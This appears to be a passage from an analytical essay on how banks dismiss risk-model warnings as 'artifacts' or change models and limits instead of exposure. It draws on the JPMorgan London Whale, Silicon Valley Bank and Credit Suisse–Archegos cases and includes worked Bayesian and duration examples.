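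*Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) considers lenders who review cases in which a model's prediction is uncertain. It treats refusing a loan that the model leaned towards granting as the most troubling kind of override, because the refusal may reflect bias against the applicant. Granting a loan that the model leaned towards refusing is the kind most likely to help applicants from groups with little data, if the lender can supply the missing context.

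### How far this extends to rare, large losses

The lending evidence supports letting people overrule a model when they can name a relevant fact that the model lacks and don't gain personally from the laxer decision. The case for overruling it is weaker when the model already has plenty of data and the hard part is combining it. Pressure to win business or meet a target weakens the case further.

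Some overrides of trading limits would pass that test. For example, a trader may know that a hedge, a position meant to offset losses on another, is missing from the bank's risk system. A risk officer can check that claim and rerun the calculation. A trader's belief that the market will recover is a much weaker reason for an override, especially if the trader's bonus depends on keeping the position.

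The studies provide less evidence about whether people can judge rare disasters. Costello and colleagues followed borrowers for two months, and the loans in the Chinese study averaged about 160,000 yuan. Researchers could measure the value of discretion in these two studies because thousands of small decisions produced results quickly. The content of the auditing experiment was closer to a risk warning, since the evidence concerned losses that a bank had understated. But its participants faced no real client or colleague with money at stake, and it tested how much weight they gave a source, not whether they could foresee a loss.

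It is also hard to learn from experience whether overrides are sound. Suppose a chief risk officer dismisses five serious limit breaches a year. Each dismissal earns the bank $5 million but carries a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss. The expected loss is $10 million, twice the gain. Yet if the breaches are independent, there is a 60% chance that ten years will pass without a disaster, leaving the officer with a record of 50 successful overrides and $250 million in profits. It would take about 300 dismissals without a disaster, or 60 years at that pace, to be 95% confident that the risk was below 1%. Real breaches would take even longer to judge, because they tend to occur together when markets fall.

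## Calling a warning a model artifact

A chief risk officer can't wait decades to learn whether dismissing serious breaches is safe, so an argument over a serious warning tends to be about whether the number is right. Whoever wants to keep the exposure can say the number is wrong because it is a model artifact. That is sometimes true, but the claim changes how the firm handles the warning before anyone has established whether it is.

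### From a breach to a repair job

The example desk's VaR of $2.80 million is over its $2.5 million limit. While the firm treats this as a breach, a risk officer must resolve or escalate it. If the head of the desk persuades the officer that the model is at fault, the problem goes to the modelling team instead. That team, which is not responsible for how many shares the desk holds, adds the fault to its list of repairs and ranks it by how many users it affects and how hard it is to fix.

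Meanwhile the desk keeps its shares and may buy more. The breach either disappears from the risk committee's report or stays with a note that a fix is under way, so directors have little reason to ask questions. Unlike a waiver, an artifact claim needs no end date or named person who accepted the risk, because it implies there is no risk to accept.

Calling a warning a model artifact also shifts the burden of proof. A desk that breaches a limit has to justify staying over it, but once the figure is called an artifact, the risk officer has to show that it is right, usually while knowing less about the positions than the traders do.

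The question of whether the model is faulty is separate from whether the desk may keep the exposure until someone finds out. Suppose a repair will take six weeks, cutting the position for that long would cost $200,000, and the cut would avert an average loss of $5 million if the risk is real. Under the cost rule for investigations, the temporary cut pays if the chance that the risk is real exceeds 4%. The modelling team can look for a fault while the position is smaller, and the desk can buy the shares back if the team finds one.

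### Four explanations of an alarming number

An alarming figure can come from bad data or code, a wrong assumption, caution deliberately built into the model, or real risk. People tend to call any of the first three an "artifact", although each needs a different test.

A sensible first step is to work out what changed since the last acceptable figure. Staff can start from last month's calculation and update the model, positions and market data one at a time to measure how much each contributed to the change. On the example desk, the whole rise in VaR came from the volatility estimate, so the dispute is about one number that anyone can check against recent prices.

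If the cause is bad data or code, someone should be able to name the faulty record or formula, correct it and rerun the calculation. A colleague who codes the calculation independently should get the same corrected figure. As with the borrower flags, the corrected result may still require action. If double-counting one trade inflated the desk's VaR by 10%, the corrected figure is $2.55 million, which is still over the limit.

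That kind of check misses a wrong assumption, because the data are accurate and the code does what its author intended. The model may treat two securities as unrelated when one reliably offsets the other. To test the claim, someone outside the desk should choose a replacement assumption, and staff should compare both versions of the model with past results. The comparison needs plenty of data, because even an accurate 99% VaR model whose errors are independent from day to day has an 8% chance of going 250 trading days without a loss larger than VaR. One such year is therefore weak evidence that the model overstates risk, but two in a row are much stronger evidence, since an accurate model would produce them less than 1% of the time.

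Deliberate caution should be recorded in design documents that predate the warning. Suppose the designers added a 25% margin to every VaR figure. Removing it lowers the desk's figure from $2.80 million to $2.24 million. But if the committee chose the $2.5 million limit using figures that included the margin, the equivalent limit without it is $2 million, and the desk is still in breach. A constant margin also raises every day's figure in the same proportion, so it can explain a consistently high figure but not a sudden rise.

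If a warning reflects real risk, a measure built on different assumptions should rise as well. If the newest trades caused the increase, removing them from the calculation should bring the figure down. This second check isn't conclusive, because a flawed model may also react to new trades, especially if they are of a kind its designers never considered. Daily gains and losses that grow larger than the usual range are better evidence, though by then the firm may already have lost money.

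### How far a test should change the odds

Suppose that one in five comparable warnings at a bank has turned out to reflect real risk, so the chance before any test is 20%. The desk proposes a test that 90% of artifacts would pass and that 20% of real risks would also pass, by luck or because the test is imperfect. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that the risk is real after a pass:

P(real | pass) = (0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.9) = 0.053

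The test is informative either way. Passing it lowered the chance from 20% to 5.3%, and failing it would have raised the chance to 67%. But 5.3% is still above the 4% at which the temporary cut becomes worthwhile, so in this example the desk should reduce its position even after a pass.

Now suppose there is no test, and the head of the desk would say "artifact" whether or not the risk was real. Both conditional probabilities are 100%, so hearing "artifact" leaves the chance of a real risk at 20%. This is true even if the head of the desk is very senior, or if three traders who would also say "artifact" in either case agree. Someone who occasionally admits to a real problem provides a little more information. If that person says "artifact" for 95% of artifacts and 80% of real risks, hearing it lowers the chance to about 17%.

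A desk can also weaken a good test by choosing which results to report. If it runs three independent tests of the same quality and reports only that one favoured it, the chance that the risk is real is about 11%, twice the chance after a favourable result from a single planned test. Almost half of real risks would be wrongly cleared by at least one of the three tests. The risk officer therefore needs to know how many tests the desk ran, and preferably to agree on the test before anyone sees a result.

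The result also depends on how likely real risk seemed before the test. If the chance was 50%, a pass on the original test would lower it to 18%. An officer who has already seen other measures exceed their limits should start with a higher estimate than one who is looking at a single odd result.

### The $6.3 billion figure at JPMorgan

JPMorgan Chase's 2012 losses led to an unusually detailed public record of such a dispute. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013) reconstructs the case from internal emails, documents and interviews. The warnings came from statistical models, not machine-learning systems.

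The losses arose in the bank's Chief Investment Office (CIO), which invested its excess deposits. Traders in London ran the CIO's Synthetic Credit Portfolio, a collection of credit derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on companies' creditworthiness. *Proposed Regulatory Capital Rules*, a letter that Subcommittee chairman Senator Carl Levin sent to bank regulators after the Subcommittee's hearing in March 2013, summarises how the trouble began. In late 2011, senior management told the CIO to reduce its risk-weighted assets, the risk-adjusted total that regulators use to calculate how much capital a bank must hold. The traders estimated that selling enough positions would cost between $400 million and $516 million. Ina Drew, who headed the CIO, asked whether they could avoid a fire sale.

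The CIO wanted to lower a measure of risk, so its traders added long positions that were supposed to offset the portfolio's large existing short positions, which gained when companies' credit worsened. These trades made the portfolio more complicated and much larger. Between January and March 2012, its notional size, the face value to which its contracts referred, tripled from about $51 billion to about $157 billion.

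The *comprehensive risk measure* (CRM) was one component of risk-weighted assets. It estimated, with 99% confidence, how much a portfolio could lose over a year of severe market stress. JPMorgan used it to calculate capital, not to manage its desks day to day, and began sending the results to its divisions only in 2011. At the end of February 2012, the CIO's CRM reached $6.3 billion, an increase of more than 300% in less than seven weeks.

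Peter Weiland, the CIO's head of market risk, wrote on 2 March that the result was "garbage" and "difficult for us to imagine". Five days later, the head of the quantitative research team that developed the model defended it in an email to Drew and others. According to Levin's letter, he attributed the increase to $33 billion of credit derivatives that the CIO had added over the same seven weeks.

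Weiland had some reason to be puzzled. If the portfolio's notional size was near $51 billion at the start of the seven weeks, it had grown by about two-thirds while the CRM had more than quadrupled. But notional size is a poor guide to risk, because two positions of equal size can offset each other almost completely or lose money together. The bank could have found out whether the new trades caused the jump by calculating the CRM for the January portfolio and then adding those trades in stages. If the old positions still produced the old figure, the new trades were the cause, and the bank would then have needed to check whether the model handled them properly.

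The figure reached Drew, who had the authority to act on it. She was writing to her staff about the CRM results by 8 March but didn't order the traders to stop until 23 March, three weeks after Weiland's email. Levin argues that the bank could have avoided the very large trades of late March if it had heeded the CRM. The timing supports him, because the portfolio grew by about $106 billion over the quarter and only $33 billion of that growth had been used to explain the February figure.

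### The people who could have objected

The risk managers were poorly placed to force a decision. The CIO had no chief risk officer of its own until early 2012. Before that, its most senior risk manager, Weiland, reported to Drew, who was responsible for the trades he was measuring. Weiland told the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations that enforcing the risk limits was not part of his job. The quantitative researchers who defended the CRM worked outside the CIO and could explain the number, but they didn't run the portfolio.

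Besides the CRM warning, the portfolio breached all five limits that the Subcommittee examined. These limits covered VaR, two measures of sensitivity to *credit spreads* (the extra interest that investors demand for lending to riskier companies), estimated losses under stress, and losses already incurred. The Subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the CIO's limits and advisory thresholds between January and the end of April 2012.

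Warnings from several measures at once should have made an artifact a less likely explanation for any one of them. For example, if the chance of real risk is 20% after the first warning, and a second measure would breach its limit in 90% of cases of real risk but only 30% of artifacts, a second breach raises the chance to 43%. The five measures at JPMorgan weren't independent, because they drew on many of the same positions and prices, and one bad data feed could have disturbed several of them. But the losses already incurred didn't depend on a forecast, and if anything, the traders' valuations understated them. JPMorgan later restated its results, raising the portfolio's first-quarter loss from $719 million to more than $1.4 billion.

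### The figure the CIO preferred

In January 2012, a portfolio at JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office (CIO) pushed both the CIO and the whole bank over their value-at-risk (VaR) limits. Jamie Dimon, the bank's chief executive, approved a temporary increase in the bank-wide limit. At the end of the month, the CIO began using a new VaR model. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations found that the CIO's reported VaR immediately fell from $132 million to $66 million, which ended the breach without the traders having to sell anything. Silicon Valley Bank and Credit Suisse later also changed a model or a limit while keeping the exposure.

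This number needed at least as much scrutiny as the CRM. An overnight fall of 50% with roughly the same positions can come only from the model, so somebody had to show that the old model had been wrong by a factor of two. JPMorgan's own investigation, published in 2013, showed that little of this work had been done. Business Insider's *How The London Whale Debacle Is Partly The Result Of An Error* quotes an appendix on how the model was built. A quantitative analyst in London built it, and it ran through a series of spreadsheets that staff filled in by copying and pasting data from one to the next. On 23 January, while the CIO was trying to get the model approved, the trader who supervised the analyst wrote to tell him to keep up the pressure.

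One spreadsheet contained a simple arithmetic error. It was supposed to calculate relative changes in hazard rates, which are estimates of how likely a company is to default in a given period, by dividing each change by the average of the old and new rates:

intended change = (new − old) / [(new + old) / 2]

Instead, it divided the change by their sum:

calculated change = (new − old) / (new + old)

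The second result is always exactly half the first. If a hazard rate rises from 2% to 2.2%, the relative change should be about 9.5%, but the spreadsheet would give 4.8%. VaR depends on how much rates move, so halving every movement would roughly halve the VaR of a simple portfolio. Treasury & Risk's *spreadsheet snags* (2013) also reports that the bank blamed a formula error for lowering the CIO's VaR. It isn't clear how much of the fall from $132 million to $66 million this mistake caused, because the new model also differed from the old one in other ways.

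Other warning signs about the new model got little attention. According to Project Finance International's *JPMorgan flaws should ring alarms everywhere*, some inputs were out of date, and someone in another part of the bank spotted an error in the CIO's VaR calculation. Staff treated one error as isolated, although it was a good reason to look for others.

According to the same article, Drew also described one day's loss as an eight-standard-deviation event. If daily results follow the normal distribution, a loss that large should occur about once in several trillion years. The loss therefore shows that the estimated standard deviation was far too small, that the normal distribution was the wrong one, or both, rather than that the bank was extraordinarily unlucky. It was strong evidence of a model artifact that understated risk.

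The CIO's head of market risk called the $6.3 billion figure garbage within days, before the people who produced it had explained it. The $66 million figure came from a model whose builder had a manager who wanted it approved quickly, and that model stayed in use for more than three months. JPMorgan went back to the old model in May 2012, when it disclosed the losses, and roughly doubled the first-quarter VaR it had reported for the CIO.

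This pattern can distort a bank's figures even when everyone is honest. Suppose a bank has 20 models, and ten overstate risk by 20% while ten understate it by 20%, so that on average they are right. If staff investigate only the figures they dislike, they will find and correct the ten that are too high, and every correction will be legitimate. The bank will then understate its risk by an average of 10%.

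### The bank's explanations

JPMorgan admitted making mistakes but denied trying to deceive anyone. A spokesman said that senior management "acted in good faith" and had already taken significant steps to fix the problems, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate report slams JPMorgan for risky trades*. Dimon called the affair "a tempest in a teapot" in April 2012. He later told Congress that he had believed then that the losses weren't large, but had been "dead wrong".

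The CIO had started work on the new VaR model in 2011, before the January breach, because staff thought the old model overstated risk and because new capital rules were coming. That counts against the idea that somebody invented the model in January to get rid of the breach. But those reasons don't explain why the bank put the model into use before checking its spreadsheets properly, and the breach gave the CIO a strong reason to hurry.

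Weiland's reaction to the CRM is easier to defend than the handling of the VaR model. The CRM was a fairly new measure that the bank didn't use to run its trading desks, and it had moved by an amount that looked absurd. He was right to ask the model's developers to explain the jump. The failure was that the traders kept buying after the developers gave a specific explanation based on the CIO's own trades.

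The Subcommittee was harsher. Its report, quoted in the same newspaper, said that the warning signs "were disregarded or rationalized". It also accused the bank of omitting data about the portfolio from its reports to its main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which said that the bank had misinformed it. Most of this could be true even if senior managers acted in good faith, since people below them made many of the decisions. But the bank's defence is mainly about intent, and a sincere claim that a figure is an artifact deserves no more weight than an insincere one if the person would have made it whether or not it was true.

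### Why the loss doesn't prove the measure right

By December 2012 the portfolio had lost more than $6.2 billion, close to the $6.3 billion in the February report. The Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *Senate Hearing 113-96, Volume 1* (2013) lists Weiland among the witnesses at the March 2013 hearing, where he testified that the figure he had dismissed had proved accurate. Levin offers the February estimate as his best example of a model accurately predicting dollar losses.

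The match proves much less than that. The CRM estimated a loss so extreme that there should be only about a 1% chance of exceeding it in a year of severe stress. It wasn't a forecast of what the CIO would lose in 2012. If the measure was accurate, a loss of around that size was very unlikely, so the actual loss does little to confirm it. Suppose instead that the model understated the danger and the true chance of such a loss was 10%. The loss would then be ten times as likely as if the CRM were accurate, so it favours the view that the CRM was too low.

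The CRM and the eventual loss were also not comparable, because the CRM estimated losses in a year of severe stress, while the actual losses occurred in what Levin's letter calls a "relatively benign credit environment". The portfolio that lost the money was much bigger than the one used to calculate the February figure. A CRM calculated at the end of March could have been far above $6.3 billion, and the eventual loss would then not have seemed to match it.

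The model could even have been right to warn of large losses while missing their cause. A portfolio that is very large relative to its market can lose money because its owner has nobody to sell to, and other traders who know this can demand a worse price. A measure based mainly on defaults and credit spreads might miss that danger and still produce a large number. Testing the CRM properly would have required many portfolios over many years. Even 100 independent portfolio-years would produce only about one loss beyond a 99% threshold, with a 37% chance of none.

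The loss does refute Weiland's claim on 2 March that a figure like $6.3 billion was too large to imagine. Dismissing the CRM could therefore be a mistake even if the CRM was inaccurate. Its figure only had to be plausible enough that the bank should stop adding to the portfolio until someone had checked. The evidence that it was plausible was available in early March, and would have been just as good if the market had turned and the portfolio had made money.

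### When the warning comes from machine learning

There is no known public case of a financial firm dismissing a machine-learning warning as an artifact, but it may still happen. The dispute over the CRM became public because the bank lost billions and a Senate committee obtained its emails. A similar dispute over a fraud score or an anomaly detector would normally stay inside the firm, especially if the dismissal turned out to be correct.

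A warning is probably easier to dismiss as an artifact when the model is opaque. Anyone who dislikes a neural network's score can say that the network learned a meaningless pattern from its training data, or that the case is unlike anything in that data. Both faults are common enough to be believable, and the speaker doesn't have to point to a particular formula. The quantitative researchers at JPMorgan could answer Weiland by pointing to $33 billion of trades, but the developers of a neural network may have no such answer.

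A warning from an opaque model is harder to overrule than one from a VaR calculation if warnings stand until someone demonstrates a fault, but much easier to overrule if warnings lapse unless someone can explain them. A firm that uses machine learning therefore needs to decide in advance who has the burden of proof and who rules on claims that a warning is a model artifact.

Staff can test a claim that a warning is a model artifact without fully understanding the network. They can correct a disputed input and see whether the score changes, compare the score with that of a simpler model, or check how earlier cases with similar scores turned out. If the warning disappears after developers retrain the model, staff can run the new version on old cases that investigators have confirmed as real. If it misses many of them, the retraining has also weakened the model's ability to detect real cases.

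These tests are usually less decisive than finding a wrong formula. If 70% of artifacts and 50% of real risks would pass one of them, a pass lowers a 20% chance of real risk only to about 15%. Tools that estimate how much each input contributed to a score can help, but different tools may give different answers for the same case. A desk that can choose among them can pick the most favorable answer, just as it could by running three tests and reporting only the best result.

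Replacing an opaque model with a readable one wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. The formula that halved movements in hazard rates was in a spreadsheet. Anyone with access could have read it and checked it in a few minutes with two made-up rates and a calculator.

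## Changing the limit or the model instead of the exposure

A firm can end a breach without selling anything if it raises the limit or lowers the measured risk with a milder scenario, a new assumption or different data. JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office ended a breach with a new VaR model. Silicon Valley Bank, which failed in March 2023, changed its assumptions about depositors. Credit Suisse used a milder scenario and higher limits for Archegos, an investment firm whose collapse cost the bank about $5.5 billion in 2021. These warnings came from financial models and stress scenarios, not machine learning.

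Changing the data may leave the least trace. Suppose a loan officer has to enter a forecast of a borrower's sales, and the rating model rejects the borrower. The officer enters a slightly higher forecast and tries again. If each new forecast has an independent 20% chance of passing, five new forecasts give the borrower a 67% chance of passing at least once. Unless the system stores every attempt, the approved loan looks the same as one that passed the first time.

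### How a longer deposit life ends a breach

Assumptions about deposits are harder to check than a sales forecast. Most depositors can withdraw their money whenever they like, so the bank has to estimate from past behaviour how long it will stay. The estimate matters because banks hold loans and bonds for years. When interest rates rise, fixed-rate bonds lose value, but deposits that pay little interest become more valuable to the bank because replacing them would cost more. This benefit grows the longer the deposits stay.

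*Economic value of equity* (EVE) combines the two effects. It is the present value of what a bank owns minus the present value of what it owes. To measure interest-rate risk, the bank calculates how far EVE would fall if rates jumped. A quick approximation uses *duration*, which is roughly the percentage by which something's value changes when rates move by one percentage point:

fall in EVE ≈ rate rise × (asset duration × assets − deposit duration × deposits)

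Suppose a bank has $100 billion of assets with a duration of three years, $90 billion of deposits and an EVE of $10 billion. Its limit on losses from a two-point rise in rates is 20% of EVE. The assets would lose $6 billion. How much of that loss the deposits offset depends on how long the bank assumes they will stay, which for deposits that pay no interest is about the same as their duration.

| Assumed deposit life | Fall in the value of deposits owed | Fall in EVE | Share of EVE |
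|---|---|---|---|
| Depositors leave at once | $0 | $6.0 billion | 60% |
| 2 years | $3.6 billion | $2.4 billion | 24% (breach) |
| 2.5 years | $4.5 billion | $1.5 billion | 15% |
| 3 years | $5.4 billion | $0.6 billion | 6% |

Adding less than three months to the two-year assumption would end the breach. To end it by cutting risk, the bank would have to sell about $6.7 billion of typical assets and hold the proceeds in cash.

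The new assumption also lets the bank take more risk. With a three-year deposit life, the bank could lengthen the duration of its assets from 3 to 3.7 years before it reached the limit again. If depositors in fact stay for two years, a two-point rise in interest rates would then reduce EVE by 38%, compared with 20% in the model, and leave the bank in more danger than when it was in breach.

### Silicon Valley Bank's interest-rate limits

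Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) served technology start-ups and their investors. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021, when its customers were raising money easily, and it put much of their cash into long-dated bonds. At the end of 2022, the bonds it planned to hold to maturity had an average duration of 6.2 years, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's 2023 review of the failure. About 94% of deposits were uninsured, so the customers who held most of the money had good reason to withdraw it at the first sign of trouble.

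SVB had breached its own limits on long-term interest-rate risk on and off since 2017, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. An internal supervisory report cited in the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics* recorded that the bank was over its economic value of equity (EVE) limits in the last quarter of 2021, shortly before rates began to rise.

These breaches reached the risk committee of SVB's board. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas* (SVBFG was the bank's parent company) found no evidence that the full board knew about them. The board's statement of how much risk it would accept left out EVE. It relied on net interest income, the interest a bank earns on its assets minus the interest it pays on its funding, and tested this only against a gradual one-percentage-point fall in interest rates over 12 months.

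Higher interest rates would reduce the value of SVB's bonds, and therefore its economic value of equity (EVE), but managers expected higher rates to raise the bank's income over the next year. They therefore worried more about falling rates. Their pay depended on short-term earnings and share returns, with no adjustment for risk.

In April 2022, SVB lengthened the assumed duration of its deposits, citing a consultant's study and its own analysis. This reduced the measured mismatch between its assets and deposits without removing any risk. The Federal Reserve called the change poorly supported. Many of the deposits were too new to have much history, the customers were unusual, and deposits tend to leave sooner when rates rise rapidly. SVB also did not back-test its interest-rate model by comparing past estimates with what then happened.

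The bank had started removing its hedges against rising rates a month earlier. This lengthened the duration of its securities, which managers expected the longer deposit duration to offset. As in the invented example, the new assumption made a riskier portfolio look acceptable. Even so, EVE got worse throughout 2022.

The Federal Reserve Office of Inspector General's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) calls the complete removal of the hedges "a significant error". Interest rates rose from 0.25% in March 2022 to 4.5% in December. Over the year, unrealised losses on the bonds that SVB planned to hold to maturity grew from about $1.3 billion to $15.2 billion, nearly as much as the bank's $15.5 billion of capital.

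SVB's managers had reasons to avoid cutting the exposure, but those reasons had no bearing on how long depositors would stay. Long-term rates had fallen below short-term ones, which often precedes a recession and lower rates, and if rates fell, the hedges would have reduced the bank's income. Selling some of the bonds classed as held to maturity would generally have forced SVB to show the whole group at market value.

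The evidence available in April 2022 is a stronger argument against the April assumption than the run that destroyed the bank in March 2023. Even a good estimate of how long deposits normally stay can fail in a panic, so the run doesn't prove that the assumption was unreasonable. Bloomberg Law reports that SVB's last annual report, published 14 days before the collapse, dropped the EVE figure without explanation after the bank had disclosed it for a decade.

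### Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity tests

SVB did something similar with a second set of warnings. A *liquidity stress test* estimates how much cash a bank would need if customers withdrew deposits and drew on their credit lines over a set period. From July 2022, regulations required SVB, because of its size, to hold enough liquid assets to cover the cash needs its own test projected over 30 days. It failed the test repeatedly.

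The test was itself a revised model, replacing a version that supervisors had told SVB in 2021 was too mild. It revealed weaknesses that the bank then had to report. The 30-day shortfall was roughly $18 billion at the end of August 2022, and the 90-day shortfall was roughly $23 billion at the end of September.

Managers and supervisors described the 30-day figure as an "operational" shortfall. They meant that SVB owned plenty of securities but hadn't yet arranged enough ways to turn them into cash quickly. That was accurate, but it was a poor reason to worry less, because customers withdrawing money need to be paid in cash.

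In October, SVB changed how the test treated credit lines that customers hadn't yet used and the cash it needed for payments during the day. The changes cut the 30-day requirement by about $8 billion and $5 billion, which together equal 72% of the August shortfall, although the shortfall had probably changed by October. SVB also took steps to improve its actual funding, such as borrowing more from the Federal Home Loan Banks, a group of government-sponsored lenders, and trying to expand its capacity to borrow against securities. It hadn't finished that work by March 2023.

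The Federal Reserve could not establish why managers had changed the assumptions, but it concluded that altering a model is not an appropriate way to restore compliance with a limit. Supervisors had planned to review the changes the next year, and the Fed said the size and timing of the changes gave them enough reason to express concern. Its *Key Takeaways* makes the same criticism of both the interest-rate and liquidity measures, saying that SVB lowered its measured risks without fully addressing the underlying risks.

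Examiners who reviewed the test in early 2023 also doubted SVB's assumption that a large part of the withdrawals in a crisis would come between days 31 and 90. Moving $10 billion of expected withdrawals from day 20 to day 40 cuts a 30-day shortfall by $10 billion, even though the bank will eventually need the same amount of cash. On 9 March 2023, customers withdrew about $42 billion, and by 10 March they had asked for another $100 billion. California's banking regulator closed SVB that day. By May, the estimated cost to the federal deposit insurance fund was about $16.1 billion.

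### Archegos and the distrusted model

Credit Suisse's warnings were about a client, Archegos, which managed the fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Archegos made large bets on a few companies' shares, many through *equity swaps*. In these swaps, the bank pays the client any gains on a block of shares, and the client pays the bank for any losses, without owning the shares. The bank typically buys the shares as a hedge, so if the client can't pay, the bank is left holding shares that have fallen. To protect itself, the bank demands collateral, known as *margin*.

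The main account is Credit Suisse's *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), which the law firm Paul, Weiss prepared for a committee of the bank's board. In 2019, Credit Suisse agreed to cut the standard margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20% to 7.5%. The margin was also fixed in dollars, so if a $100 million position doubled in value, the original $7.5 million would cover only 3.75% of it. By September 2020, margin averaged 5.9% of the swap portfolio.

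The bank's first measure of the risk was *potential exposure*, an estimate, at a 95% confidence level, of how much it could lose if Archegos defaulted. The limit was $20 million. Potential exposure rose from zero on 20 March 2020 to about $203 million three weeks later and $528 million by 24 August, more than 26 times the limit. The bank's records listed the breach as needing correction for 169 days.

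Staff distrusted these figures. Credit Suisse had changed its method in January 2020 and was using a simplified model for equity swaps until a better one was ready. Some of the large jumps turned out to come from bad data or calculation errors. Staff therefore tended either to investigate a high figure slowly or to discount it as unreliable. This repeated the artifact argument, but with more evidence than JPMorgan's head of market risk had for calling a figure garbage.

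But the flaws affected the measure for clients in general, and nobody showed that they explained the figure for Archegos. Archegos was also far over its limit on a second measure, based on stress scenarios. In mid-July 2020, the bank estimated that it would lose $604 million on Archegos in a market crash, after subtracting margin, against a limit of $250 million. A week later the estimate was $828 million. From then on, Archegos was in breach almost every week until it defaulted.

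### A milder scenario and higher limits

The scenario behind those figures, "Severe Equity Crash", assumed that shares would fall by 30% in developed markets and 45% in emerging ones. In late August 2020, the head of the risk unit inside the business that served Archegos asked to use "Bad Week" instead, which assumed falls of 20% and 30%. He argued that Archegos owned easily sold shares in large companies, and that Credit Suisse could end the swaps on any day. The bank's independent credit-risk department agreed, and the milder scenario stayed in use until February 2021.

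Because the bank subtracts margin from the loss, a slightly milder scenario can greatly reduce the result. Suppose a client has a net $5 billion of shares in developed markets and has posted $700 million of margin. A 30% fall would expose the bank to a loss of $800 million, and a 20% fall to a loss of $300 million. Reducing the assumed fall by one-third therefore reduces the exposure by 63%.

At the time, staff could also have found a weakness in the reasons for the switch. A right to end the swaps on any day protects the bank only if it is willing to use that right and can sell the shares before the price drops. In April 2020, Archegos's losses gave the bank a contractual right to terminate the swaps, but the bank chose not to. By January 2021, Archegos estimated that selling its whole portfolio would take two weeks to a month.

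Even under "Bad Week", the exposure was nearly twice the limit on 1 September. When a committee of senior executives discussed Archegos at the end of that month, the head of the business's risk unit listed four actions to deal with the breaches. One was to move the swaps to another of the bank's British subsidiaries, which was willing to accept larger losses under stress. The move also had another purpose, because Credit Suisse was winding down the first subsidiary, but it did not make Archegos safer. When the swaps moved in December, Archegos immediately exceeded the new subsidiary's $800 million threshold as well.

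Archegos moved $500 million of hard-to-sell shares away from Credit Suisse and added bets that the market as a whole would fall. Those bets reduced the scenario figure more than they reduced the risk. If a client owns $1 billion of one company's shares and has a $1 billion bet against a market index, a scenario in which everything falls by 20% shows no loss. But if the company's shares fall by half while the index stays flat, the client loses $500 million. The lower scenario figure also gave Archegos a basis for adding to its positions.

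In early 2021, Credit Suisse's credit-risk department cut Archegos's credit rating because its portfolio had become more concentrated and its borrowing had grown. At about the same time, the department raised Archegos's potential-exposure limit from $20 million to $50 million, although the bank's guidance allowed no more than $10 million for a client with the new rating. It also doubled the scenario limit to $500 million. Archegos still exceeded its scenario limit, and its portfolio at the bank grew from about $9.5 billion in September 2020 to $21 billion by March 2021.

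### The delay over margin

Credit Suisse could have reduced its exposure directly by demanding more margin, which it had the right to do at three days' notice. Since July 2020, staff had been discussing a new system that would raise margin as the portfolio became riskier. In February 2021, software engineers calculated that applying the rules the bank already used for Archegos's ordinary share portfolio would require another $3 billion in margin. The head of the business's risk unit asked for a less demanding proposal. The new proposal came to about $1.3 billion, and Archegos ignored it.

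Credit Suisse separately asked Archegos for $750 million and got $500 million, mostly by relabelling spare collateral that the bank already held. On 8 March, the committee of senior executives decided that the bank should ask for another $250 million if Archegos hadn't made progress on the new system by the middle of the following week. Between 11 and 19 March, the bank instead paid Archegos $2.4 billion of the spare collateral it had built up as its shares rose.

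The shares in Archegos's portfolio fell sharply in the week of 22 March, and Archegos defaulted on 26 March. An extra $3 billion of margin would have covered more than half of Credit Suisse's loss, if Archegos had agreed to pay it. Credit Suisse staff feared that Archegos would take its business to another bank.

That fear was reasonable, but losing the client would have cost the bank little. Archegos brought in $15.6 million of revenue in 2018, $8.5 million in 2019 and $9.7 million in 2020 up to the September meeting. Even at the 2018 figure, dropping Archegos would have been justified if the yearly chance of losing the $828 million in the bank's own scenario was above about 2%. People at the same meeting heard that Archegos borrowed enough to hold five or six times its own money in shares. At five times, and ignoring its bets against the market, the 20% fall assumed in "Bad Week" would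 have wiped Archegos out.

Credit Suisse commissioned the investigation, so it had an interest in the result. *Only regulators can clear up Credit Suisse's Archegos mess*, a Risk.net commentary, criticizes the report for largely validating the bank's initial response, but notes that British and American regulators were also sharply critical of the business. The investigators found no fraud or ill intent among staff and thought Archegos had probably deceived the bank about its positions, but they concluded that staff still had enough information to act. Bloomberg's *Credit Suisse Claws Back Pay as It Faults Staff for Archegos* reports that the bank removed nine executives, punished 23 people in total and recovered about $70 million in pay.

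### Whether this is a habit

Investigators looked at these cases only after huge losses, so the cases can't show how often banks change a limit or a model to get rid of a breach. But Credit Suisse's internal auditors found that long breaches were common there. In October 2020, they counted 180 open limit breaches caused by new trades or changes in collateral, with an average age of 47 days, and 824 caused by market movements, with an average age of 100 days. They blamed missing deadlines and too much reliance on the judgment of individual credit officers. This is evidence that the bank tolerated breaches, but not necessarily that it changed its models to hide them.

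Counting how often models change after a breach would be misleading on its own. A model that overstates risk is more likely to cause a breach than one that understates it, so an honest review after a breach will tend to lower measured risk. A fairer comparison would include scheduled reviews of models that had drawn no complaints. If those reviews raised measured risk about as often as they lowered it, but the bank almost never corrected an understatement that was keeping a desk under its limit, the pattern would be hard to explain as an effort to improve accuracy alone.

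Another test is to compare the chances of default that different banks report for the same borrower. Two banks that make similar loans to one company may reasonably disagree. But if the banks closest to their minimum capital requirements consistently report the lower chance, and a lower figure reduces the capital they need, differences between borrowers can't explain the gap. Estimates can also be compared with actual defaults. If a model gives each of 1,000 loans a 1% chance of default, about ten should default, and if the loans are independent, the chance of 20 or more defaults is less than 1%. Loans tend to default together in a recession, so 20 defaults in one bad year would be much weaker evidence that the model understates risk than a steady excess over several years.

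### When a change is a correction

A firm that discovers a real flaw in a model should fix it, even during a breach. SVB was right to replace its first liquidity test, and Credit Suisse was right to build a better model of potential exposure. But such corrections are hard to distinguish from changes a firm makes to get a lower number.

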